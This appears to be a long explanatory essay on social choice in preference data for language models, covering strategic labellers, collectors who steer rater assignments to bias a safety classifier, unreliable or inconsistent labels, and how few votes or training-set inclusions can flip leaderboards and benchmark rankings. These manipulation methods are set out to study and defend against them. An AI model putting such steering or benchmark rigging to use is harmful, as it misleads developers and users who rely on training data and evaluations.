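Following the preference of a randomly chosen labeller doesn't avoid the problem. If every labeller has a different favourite but all share a second choice, the selected answer will be only one labeller's favourite, and the shared second choice will never win.

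This is a worst-case result, like a margin, and real preferences may rarely look like that, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for conditions under which a developer can do better. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, computes a separate maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each labeller, which is the set of weights that makes that labeller's choices most probable. It then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

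A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose three labellers give a feature the weights −3, −1 and 2. The average is slightly negative, and the third labeller can make it positive by claiming a weight of 10. The median stays at −1 no matter how much that labeller exaggerates.

With d features and n comparisons per labeller, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are:

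- the most a labeller can gain by lying is of order κ√(d/n), where κ is smaller when that labeller's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies;
- the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term again multiplied by a measure of coverage.

The conditions require rewards to be linear in the known features and policies to be able to raise or lower each feature independently. The second condition fails even for a single prompt with three answers and two features, where the averages that a policy can reach generally form a triangle instead of the required rectangle. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison and a lot of data from each person. For the term k√(d/n) to be small, the number of comparisons per labeller, n, must be much larger than k²d, which is 100,000 for a hundred labellers and ten features.

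Other researchers have proposed paying labellers so that honesty is profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. A developer could also search by computer for profitable lies. Designers of machine-learned auctions do this by penalising regret, the most that any bidder could gain by misreporting. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that the search can miss the best lie, so a rule may seem to prevent profitable lies during training and still fail against a more determined bidder. As with margins, failing to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists.

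### When standard training already rewards honesty

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging conclusion about ordinary training on pooled comparisons. They also assume linear preferences. In their setting, the finished model chooses between two answers at a time, from pairs distributed like those in training.

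If an honest labeller always picks the answer they prefer, a dishonest one can lie only about which answer that is. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in this limiting case, the trained model gives every labeller the same expected benefit as a lottery that settles each pair by following a randomly drawn labeller's choice. Lying about a pair makes the liar's less preferred answer more likely to win that pair and gains them nothing elsewhere, so ordinary training is strategyproof in this case.

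The 22 labellers in the example also misstate only directions, yet they gain because the developer uses the scores differently. In the lottery, a labeller's benefit depends on the Borda totals themselves, so moving a point from B to C hurts anyone who prefers B to C. The 22 labellers gain from lying only if coming first matters more than the size of the lead.

The tilt strength determines which case applies. The table assumes that the starting model gives the three answers equally often.

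| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt strength 1, honest labels | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Tilt strength 1, after 22 lies | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Tilt strength 10, honest labels | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
| Tilt strength 10, after 22 lies | 51% | 45% | 4% |

At a tilt strength of 1, the lies mostly replace B with C, and the liars lose unless they think B is only slightly better than C. At a tilt strength of 10, A's share rises tenfold. A developer who pushes the policy harder towards high scores therefore gives labellers more reason to lie, even if the fitting procedure stays the same.

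The guarantee also weakens when labellers don't always choose the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference picks the preferred answer perhaps 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a labeller always gains by exaggerating, that is, by choosing that answer more consistently than they honestly would, and that exaggerating further always helps a little more. The departure from the strategyproof limit shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive. To an auditor, a labeller who exaggerates in this way looks unusually careful.

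Honest reporting doesn't guarantee a good result either. If a few people care a great deal and most people lean slightly the other way, the lottery mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total benefit this causes has no upper limit. The loss was moderate on four real datasets. In the language model dataset, which had 2,387 participants, ordinary training still left some people worse off than random choice would have.

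### Honest labellers and a partial collector

The people who collect the labels have interests too. They decide who judges what, and that choice can change the result even if every label is honest.

Suppose the hundred labellers have time for only one comparison each. A collector who knows their preferences and wants C to win could assign them like this:

| Pair | Labellers assigned, by true ranking | Result |
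|---|---|---|
| A against C | 33 of the 40 who rank B, C, A | C wins 33–0 |
| B against C | All 15 with A, C, B; all 5 with C, B, A; 13 with A, B, C | C wins 20–13 |
| A against B | The other 24 with A, B, C; all 3 with B, A, C; the other 7 with B, C, A | A wins 24–10 |

C now has 53 points, A has 24 and B has 23. Everyone did the same amount of work and told the truth, yet C, which had the fewest points in the full data, comes first by 29 points. At least 15 of the 100 comparisons would have to change for another answer to win, compared with 11 of 300 in the honest, complete data, so anyone who judged the two files by their margins would trust the manipulated one more.

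Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study this kind of manipulation in *Feedback Gerrymandering* and prove that, with some electorates, a collector can produce any pattern of majorities. With three answers, 27 people are enough, even if the group as a whole favours one answer in each pair by 15 to 12 and everyone makes the same number of comparisons.

A clear majority in the full group gives some protection. If N people could judge a pair and k of them do, a lead of N − k votes or more across the whole group cannot be reversed. B leads C by 60 votes among the hundred labellers, but with 33 answers per pair, only a lead of 67 or more would be safe. If each labeller judged two pairs, giving about 67 answers per pair, a lead of 33 would be enough, so the collector could no longer make C beat B.

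### How far past judgments let a collector steer

A real collector doesn't know in advance what people will answer, so Liu and colleagues tested how much influence a collector could have knowing only each person's past judgments and the content of the new items. They used datasets in which people had already judged many items, and simulated limited time by training on only some of those judgments. The items were single chatbot responses or videos, so the labels were ratings instead of comparisons.

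The collector predicts how each person would rate each new item, starting from how people generally rate similar content and adjusting for how that person's past ratings differed. The collector then chooses the assignment with the highest or lowest total of predicted ratings. Everyone's workload and the number of people per item stay fixed, as does each panel's demographic make-up in the chatbot data. The collector therefore can't give more work to generally severe raters, and gains only by matching people with the topics on which they are severe. Once the assignment is fixed, the real ratings are used to train a model, without information about who gave them.

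For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models on random assignments that obeyed the same constraints. The table shows how much more often the steered model flagged new chatbot responses as unsafe. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, and the data come from DICES, a collection of conversational safety judgments.

| Design | People | Judgments used in training | Change in responses flagged (percentage points) | 95% interval |
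|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| BASE | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

S1 and S2 use the same people and the same 350 conversations, divided differently into past, training and test items. In S1, the steered assignment included 137 "unsafe" judgments out of 312, compared with an average of about 108 under random assignment. This modest difference pushed most responses over the flagging threshold. The steered model also made many more mistakes, flagging about two thirds of the responses that the full group considered safe.

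The other results are weaker. The S2 interval barely excludes zero, and another standard way of calculating it gives −1.4 to 11.5, which includes zero. The LARGER result depends on the comparison. Compared with the two random assignments that Liu and colleagues originally used, the steered model flagged fewer responses, by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the collector intended. On BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset, the steered model again flagged fewer responses, by 7.7 points.

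Random assignment is itself a large source of variation. In S1, the models trained on one of the original random assignments flagged nothing, and those trained on the other flagged about 31% of responses. Nobody had steered either assignment, and all the labels were honest.

The clearest evidence comes from 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. Each person rated 18 of the 288 training videos, with three people per video. Liu and colleagues steered an image model called ConvNeXt in both directions:

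| Direction | Change in average hazard score, out of 100 | Change in videos flagged as hazardous (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +3.58 (2.43 to 4.85) | +12.5 (8.6 to 16.9) |
| Down | −3.46 (−4.43 to −2.57) | −9.5 (−13.7 to −6.0) |

An accuracy test could easily miss the downward steering, under which the model's mean squared error was 0.0424, compared with 0.0419 under random assignment. Upward steering was easier to notice, with an error of 0.0485.

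The influence came from knowing what each person rates severely. The upward and downward models' average scores differed by 7.04 points. When Liu and colleagues kept each person's past deviations but shuffled which videos they belonged to, the difference disappeared (−0.23, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.39). With only 16 past ratings per person instead of 288, the difference was 2.31 points.

These experiments show what a collector could do, but not that any collector has done it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' case for strategic labellers is likewise theoretical. Many paid labellers may not care how the model turns out, or may not know enough about the other labels to lie effectively. But a single collector, whether a person or a company, can control thousands of assignments and may hold the records needed to predict the answers.

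### Limiting the collector's choices

The most effective remedy in the study was to limit the collector's choices. Liu and colleagues set half of the road-video assignments by a rule that ignored everyone's judgments and let the collector choose the rest. The difference between the upward and downward ConvNeXt models fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points, a reduction of 4.28 (3.48 to 5.12). For a second image model, ResNet50, it fell from 9.00 to 3.47 points. Neither result required additional ratings.

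Other remedies were less reliable. Fixing how many videos of each type a person must rate reduced the difference from 6.54 to 4.99 points, compared with a sham version that grouped unrelated videos. A similar rule for the chatbot data had no clear benefit and may have made steering easier in S2. Adjusting the finished model's scores against an independent set of ratings removed much of the effect on the road videos. After a simple shift in the scores, the upward model still flagged 5.6 points more videos than the models trained on random assignments. Rescaling the scores as well left differences too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

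### Why an audit of the labels would pass

An auditor who compared the stored labels with the original choices would find no errors in any of this data. The file would be complete, the workloads would be correct, and the same people would mostly give the same answers if asked again. The fitted scores would follow from the labels.

A margin wouldn't expose the problem either. Liu and colleagues show that producing a given set of majorities by reassigning people to items takes at least as many changes as producing it by flipping labels. A certificate against 50 flipped labels therefore also covers 50 changed assignments, as long as the result depends only on how many people favoured each answer. But a collector can change far more than 50. In S1, the steered assignment replaced about 298 of the 312 pairings of person and item in the random one. There is also no correct assignment to count changes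 from, whereas each click has a correct record.

An auditor can reveal the steering by putting a sample of the comparisons to new people. In the example where C wins, the file has C beating A by 33 to 0, while people drawn at random from the same population would choose A 55% of the time. The auditor must control that draw, because a collector who picks the new panel can steer the check in the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record the assignment rule and who had access to past judgments. If the developer commits in advance to a random rule and its starting number, an auditor can rerun it and confirm that each item went to the people the rule selected.

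## The view that many labels are not preferences

An audit that gives the same comparisons to new people can reveal that the original panel was steered, but it can't reveal a habit that the new people share. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, people looked at four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the example of A, B and C, B beats C by about the same ratio, and 31 of their 100 comparisons would have to be reversed to put C ahead. A preference between identical stockings could have just as large a margin, and an audit with new people would probably confirm it.

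Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of such findings to argue that researchers must establish what labels measure before combining them. Preference training assumes that each labeller has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth behind the disagreements. Most researchers who study disagreement question the last assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If they are right, a large margin among answers that people made up on the spot is not evidence of what those people want.

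### From no opinion to a settled one

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Offering "don't know" as an option can greatly change a survey's results.

Ghafouri and colleagues place non-attitudes at one end of a spectrum and stable preferences at the other. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one labeller had given the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four kinds:

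| Kind of response | One labeller's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion behind the score | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference: a judgment that depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
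| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63, 85 | Use it for training | 1 |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own judgment, calling a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no preference anyone might have about, say, a greeting. They also looked only at contradictory scores, so the table doesn't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

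Those who hold this view propose four checks on a labeller: repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, and compare responses to different questions about the same value. These checks would not reveal that two labellers consistently use different meanings of "helpful", such as "informative" and "emotionally supportive". Detecting this difference requires interviews or a statistical comparison of groups.

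### How often people contradict themselves

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). For the median labeller, 56% of their pairs differed by that much, so the people who contributed the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the typical labeller.

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts are, giving 15,000 ratings. Its creators deliberately included prompts that people disagree about. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. For those three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring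 alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

Most people were therefore fairly steady on the equivalent prompts, though a sizeable minority of ratings changed a lot. Both datasets contain scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Someone who uses the scale differently from one day to the next may still prefer the same answer every time. Few comparison datasets could show whether this happens, because they rarely include repeat answers from the same person to the same question.

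### Does filtering remove noise or people?

According to the study's abstract, removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports a weaker claim.

The more consistent half of labellers rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If the two halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

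To reach a verdict on each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five labellers and took the majority view, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels from the full group, panels from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed 11. The published 18.6% seems to add the two counts together, although no single filter would produce both sets of reversals. The study also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would reverse some close verdicts too.

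The larger problem is the measure of inconsistency, which is different from the check on repeated scores. For each labeller and each theme, such as privacy, it is

the variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme / the variance expected in random sets of the labeller's ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But suppose someone rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, and rates five prompts on another theme the same way. The ratio is about 1.1, even if this person would give the same ratings next month. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 90 and every prompt on the other theme 10 gets a ratio of 0. The measure therefore makes people's preferences look weaker when they distinguish mild cases from severe ones, and the prompts in *PluriHarms* range from benign to harmful. Severe raters may also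 get lower ratios simply because ratings close to 100 have little room to vary.

So the filter may remove people with a different opinion along with the noise. It wouldn't obviously remove a particular demographic group, because age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted the ratio. But the labellers it drops are more lenient on average, and leniency can be a considered view. *PluriHarms* found that labellers' education and experience of toxic content, together with the content of the prompt, help explain who disagrees with whom.

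Another result in the appendix counts against removing labellers entirely. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between labellers, so a developer might do better to rewrite the questions on the worst themes. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measures would improve a reward model.

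### Swapped choices that people defended

Wu corrupted the labels in a training set and also tested whether labellers would notice a change to their own choices. Fifty workers from the recruitment platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. For ten of the pairs, the worker then saw a new page with a single reply, labelled as the one they had selected, and was asked to justify the choice. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

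Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. Their justifications for swapped replies did not differ in length or timing from those for genuine choices. One worker had chosen an explanation of why the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. When the replies were swapped, the worker praised the other one, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

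It is safer to call the swaps "unreported" than "unnoticed". In 69 cases (34.5%) the justification matched the reply the worker had originally chosen, which suggests that the worker remembered the reason for the choice. Only 42 justifications (21%) clearly drew on the swapped reply, and 71 were too vague to assign to either. Language models classified the justifications, with some manual checks. Two fifths of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them in a closing questionnaire but had not objected to any.

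The experiment also does not show whether the original choices were sound, because the swap happened after the click and nobody made the same comparison twice. A person can choose for a good reason and still fail to recognise one of 40 unfamiliar texts a moment later. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more direct evidence of weak preferences.

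The swaps cast doubt on whether auditors can ask labellers to confirm the stored choice instead of using a separate record. Wu's page came close to doing this, and 91% of the wrong records passed. If a fault had swapped 10% of the labels, about 9% of all labels would still be wrong after such a check. Showing both replies again, as professional platforms often do while people work, might catch more errors, but Wu did not test this.

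### Labellers' working conditions

Some labels may depend on the state the labeller was in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained strain, for example after long exposure to violent material, come to prefer replies that validate a user's feelings at once over replies that steer the user towards help. Suppose a share f of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises a reply's chance of winning by δ. The recorded chance is then

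p + fδ, where p is the chance without the strain

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even contest becomes 53–47. More labels from the same workplaces would only measure the 53% more precisely. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often, the ideal policy at a tilt strength of 10 would turn the 53–47 split into 77–23.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent people, so an auditor who treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too confident.

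These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation for preference labellers. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it's unclear how often the same people do both jobs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose two ways to look for the effect. A company with labeller identities and timestamps could check whether preferences drift as a session goes on or as distressing prompts accumulate. Outsiders could give models 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, ambiguous safety cases and neutral facts, and measure how quickly and how strongly the replies offer validation.

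So far this is a plan without results. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, to find out whether the measurements are reliable and can distinguish the stages. It could not show that working conditions caused any difference. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for that training, so the pilot would reveal little about human labellers. Testing the effect of working conditions would require records of individual labellers or a controlled experiment.

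### What one answer per person leaves open

Even careful, rested labellers leave an ambiguity if each answers only once. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50–50 between two answers:

| Population | How often a person asked twice gives different answers | How many choose "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a passing preference that varies at random | 50% | None |
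| Half always prefer one answer, half always prefer the other | Never | None |
| Nobody has a preference, and each person tosses a coin when forced to choose | 50% | All |

A developer might average out passing moods, offer different models to two lasting camps, and stop asking people who have no view. Single forced choices look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to both repeat the question, which reveals the lasting split, and add a "no preference" button, which identifies the people with no view.

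Even a clear majority doesn't show how many people had a preference. Suppose anonymous people each made one forced choice between B and C, and B won 80–20. Anywhere from none to 40% of them might have had no preference. If 60% wanted B and the rest tossed coins, B would still get 80%. For the 52–48 split between A and B, the maximum is 96%.

Saravanan and colleagues also prove a simple way to measure lasting disagreement. Score the two possible choices +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between people's average scores. Then

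τ / 2 = how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves

In the population with two firm camps, this is 50% minus 0, so τ is 1. The formula requires a person's second answer to be independent of the first, apart from any lasting preference. Someone who picks an answer at random, then remembers and repeats it to seem consistent, will look like someone with a firm opinion. The tests used only simulated data, with 512 single answers per question plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the extra option.

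Asking each person two different questions can reveal more about what divides a population. For example, half the people in one population might like formal answers and half dislike them, while another population is divided in the same way over long answers. If everyone chooses first between a formal long answer and an informal short one, then between a formal short answer and an informal long one, both populations split 50–50 on both questions. But everyone in the first population picks the same style twice, while everyone in the second switches style to get the same length. The developer can see this difference only by keeping each person's two answers together.

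In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. As in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. With one comparison per person, a developer can recover the average weights, which are enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit. But the developer can't recover how much people differ, because a person and their exact opposite always cancel out. With two comparisons per person, the developer can in principle recover the whole distribution of weights. If each choice is scored +1 or −1, the product of a person's two scores is the same as the product for their opposite, so the products don't cancel out.

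The theorem requires linear values, a large sample, and questions that can contrast any combination of features. It also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Under that assumption, it can distinguish people who are divided over formality from people who are nearly indifferent to it because they care about length. It cannot identify people who care about nothing in the task, because the assumption excludes them.

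Ge and colleagues find that a single question is enough if it asks whether the preference exceeds a set strength, though this requires a somewhat stronger condition on the available questions. Many interfaces already record the strength of a preference, though developers usually discard it. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources, such as asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide.

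This extra information matters to a developer who cares about more than the average. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A developer who would rather not leave half the users with the worse result needs to be able to distinguish the two answers.

### Cheap repeats, and the comparison with elections

Some of these checks cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to spot a labeller who always guesses. They have a 2% chance of matching at least 15 of their earlier choices, while someone who repeats 90% of their choices has a 99% chance. Repetition doesn't identify which labels are non-attitudes when a labeller has opinions on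 some questions and guesses on others. More thorough testing, with interviews and rewordings, raises the cost by at least half.

Defenders of the noise view can say that pure guesses, like random flips, shrink a majority but don't reverse it on average. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. A majority is more likely to mislead when people without an opinion all rely on the same cue, as with the stockings. Changing the wording or the order of the answers would show how much of a majority depends on such a cue, which the margin can't show.

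One might also object that labels shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than votes. Some voters make up their minds in the booth or pick the first name on the list, and elections still count their votes towards the margin of victory.

Labels differ from votes in their purpose. An election decides who governs, and each vote counts because the person who cast it has an equal right to decide. Officials who threw out thoughtless votes would be taking that right away. A labeller has no comparable right. If a developer wants to learn which of two medical explanations is more accurate, a label is useful only as evidence, and a guess provides none. Consistency isn't enough either, since a labeller could consistently pick the longer explanation whether or not it is more accurate.

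The objection is stronger for questions such as whether a joke about religion is acceptable. A developer who trains on those labels is partly deciding whose standards the model will follow, so dropping the lenient half of the panel starts to look like taking away their vote. But if labellers should have equal standing, as voters do, the panel should also represent the people affected and know what it is deciding, and a vendor's workforce may do neither. Elections also let people abstain, so even a developer who accepts the comparison has a reason to add a "no preference" button.

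## How few comparisons decide the result

The fitted scores depend on some labels more than on others. In the example of A, B and C, reversing 11 of the 300 comparisons puts A first. For real preference data, published figures for how many comparisons decide the result range from two votes in 57,477 to several per cent of a dataset. Some readers think the small figures prove that the results are fragile, while others think they are normal in a close contest.

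If reversing a set of comparisons changes the result, the size of that set is an upper bound on the smallest number of reversals needed. A lower bound requires a proof that no set below a given size would change the result. The same is true of margins in multi-seat elections. Trying thousands of sets of ten reversals without finding one that changes the result would not establish a lower bound, because an untried set might still change it.

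### Searching for the votes that matter

Most upper bounds come from leaderboards. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into one score per model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could drop from such data to change the leader. They couldn't try every combination, because testing just the pairs of votes in an older release of the Arena's data, which has 57,477 votes, would take about 1.65 billion fits.

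Their method estimates the effect of every vote from a single fit. Imagine giving each vote a weight of 1 and turning one weight down slightly. Calculus gives the rate at which the scores respond. Extending that rate in a straight line until the weight reaches 0 (a first-order expansion) estimates what would happen without the vote. For the gap between two models' scores, the estimate is

change in gap ≈ −(y − p) × cᵀH⁻¹x

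Here y is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, and p is its fitted chance of winning. The vector x marks the two models in the vote, and c marks the two models whose score gap is being tested. The matrix H measures how tightly all the votes together constrain the scores. The factor y − p is larger in size when the result is less expected, so an upset influences the fit much more than an expected result does.

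In the example, B's score exceeds A's by 0.29. B's fitted chance against A is 57%, so each of B's wins over A has a surprise of 0.43, and the other factor is 0.028. Dropping one of these wins should therefore narrow the gap by about 0.012. By this estimate, 25 deletions would put A ahead, but 22 are enough. Later deletions have a larger effect because B's remaining wins become more surprising as the gap narrows, and because fewer votes are left to determine the scores.

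Because of such errors, Huang and colleagues use the estimates only to choose which votes to drop. They start with the two most closely matched models on either side of the cut-off, drop the votes with the largest estimated effect on the gap, and then refit the scores exactly. If the order has changed, the upper bound is certain. The check takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

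The table gives the number of votes or matches whose removal changed the leader. It includes two sports datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Judges | Size | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
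| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena were both upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model in second place, had lost once each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later version of the same model. Dropping three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

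The method also identifies the votes, so an auditor with limited time could check those records against what the voters clicked before sampling others. Deleting the two votes merely because they are surprising would be a mistake, since weak models sometimes give the better answer.

### How a search can miss a smaller change

If the method finds nothing, the ranking may still be fragile, because the method can miss cases, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. It adds up the estimated effects of single votes, but dropping several votes together can have a larger or smaller effect than that sum. It also tests only the set of votes at the top of its list, so it would miss a better combination further down. The 92 votes for MT-bench are therefore also an upper bound, and fewer might be enough.

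A second search shows how much the method matters. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also used influence scores, but picked votes one after another and counted reversals as well as deletions. The two teams found the same number of deletions for the Arena votes by language models (9), the human MT-bench votes (92) and the tennis matches (6). They differed on four other datasets:

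| Dataset | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |

If both teams fitted the scores in the same way, the smaller number in each row is the better upper bound, and the search that returned the larger number missed it. Differences in how they treated tied votes could explain part of the gap, but the figures for WebDev Arena look like a missed solution. Reversing a vote usually has about the same effect as deleting two, so if 12 reversals can change the result, it should not take 179 deletions.

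Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that adding nine votes to the Chatbot Arena data changed the leader, even though each vote had the outcome that the existing scores predicted. No one had to vote dishonestly, because choosing which models to compare was enough. A biased collector of preference data has the same power.

### What a close contest should look like

The top two models in Chatbot Arena were successive versions of one model, so their nearly equal scores are unsurprising. Huang and colleagues find that rankings are generally more fragile when the scores are closer. Their random deletion tests also support this. In 100 trials on each dataset, they dropped a random 1% of the votes. The leader changed in 23 of the Arena trials and in none of the trials on other datasets.

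If two equally good models receive N votes between them, the lead has a standard deviation of √N votes. For N = 57,477 that is about 240, so a two-vote lead could easily be due to chance, and statisticians would usually call a lead significant only if it reached about 470 votes. Deleting 470 of the winner's votes, only 0.8% of the total, would erase that lead. A lead can therefore pass the usual significance test and still fail a standard that requires the result to survive any deletion of 1%.

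This makes a fixed percentage a poor test of robustness. A barely significant lead is 0.2% of a million votes but 12% of 278. Huang and colleagues class the tennis data as robust at the 1% level because six matches are 2.16% of 278, even though six upsets in a season would not be surprising.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which one model ranks above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Dropping 29 votes changed which models were in first place, compared with two votes for the ordinary ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model just below a cut-off had to overtake the one above it by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets it still took less than 5% of the votes. If a developer reports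 intervals, it therefore takes far more errors to make the result badly wrong, but intervals describe random variation and don't guarantee that the result would survive the deletion of votes chosen to change it.

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. A wide gap in ability would produce the same robustness even with careless judges. Separating the two explanations would require expert and casual votes on the same closely matched models.

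A small number of votes can also change lower places on a leaderboard. Using about 100,000 Arena votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that manipulated votes amounting to less than 2% of the total could often lift a model by two or three places. They trace this weakness to the Borda count behind the Bradley–Terry fit, which lets votes about other models affect a model's rank. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had appeared in more votes.

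All these results concern the ranking of finished models, and changing the leader of Chatbot Arena doesn't change any model's answers. The data also differs from training data. The Arena release covers 64 models, so each took part in about 1,800 votes on average, while a reward model has to score an unlimited number of answers and is usually trained on one label per pair. Its ranking of two answers could therefore be more fragile than a leaderboard, because so few labels bear on it directly, or less fragile, because thousands of labels about similar answers influence the same parameters. Leaderboard figures can't show which effect is larger.

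### Exact margins for benchmark rankings

For some rankings, researchers can calculate the margin exactly. A benchmark is a collection of test tasks, with a rule that ranks models by their combined results. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They ask how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it to first place, assuming the model then gets a perfect score on each of those tasks. These numbers count whole tasks, so they are not comparable with counts of human votes.

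The margin is easy to calculate if the rule is the ordinary average. Suppose a model averages 60% over ten tasks and the leader averages 66%, so the model is 60 percentage points behind in total. If its two weakest tasks are at 50%, a perfect score on one would add only 50 points, but perfect scores on both would add 100, so the margin is two tasks.

The other rules they study need different calculations:

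- Under the median, the model needs enough tasks on which it reaches the best rival's median score.
- Under pairwise majority, it must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.
- Under the mean win rate, its score is the share of models that it matches or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Without ties, this gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

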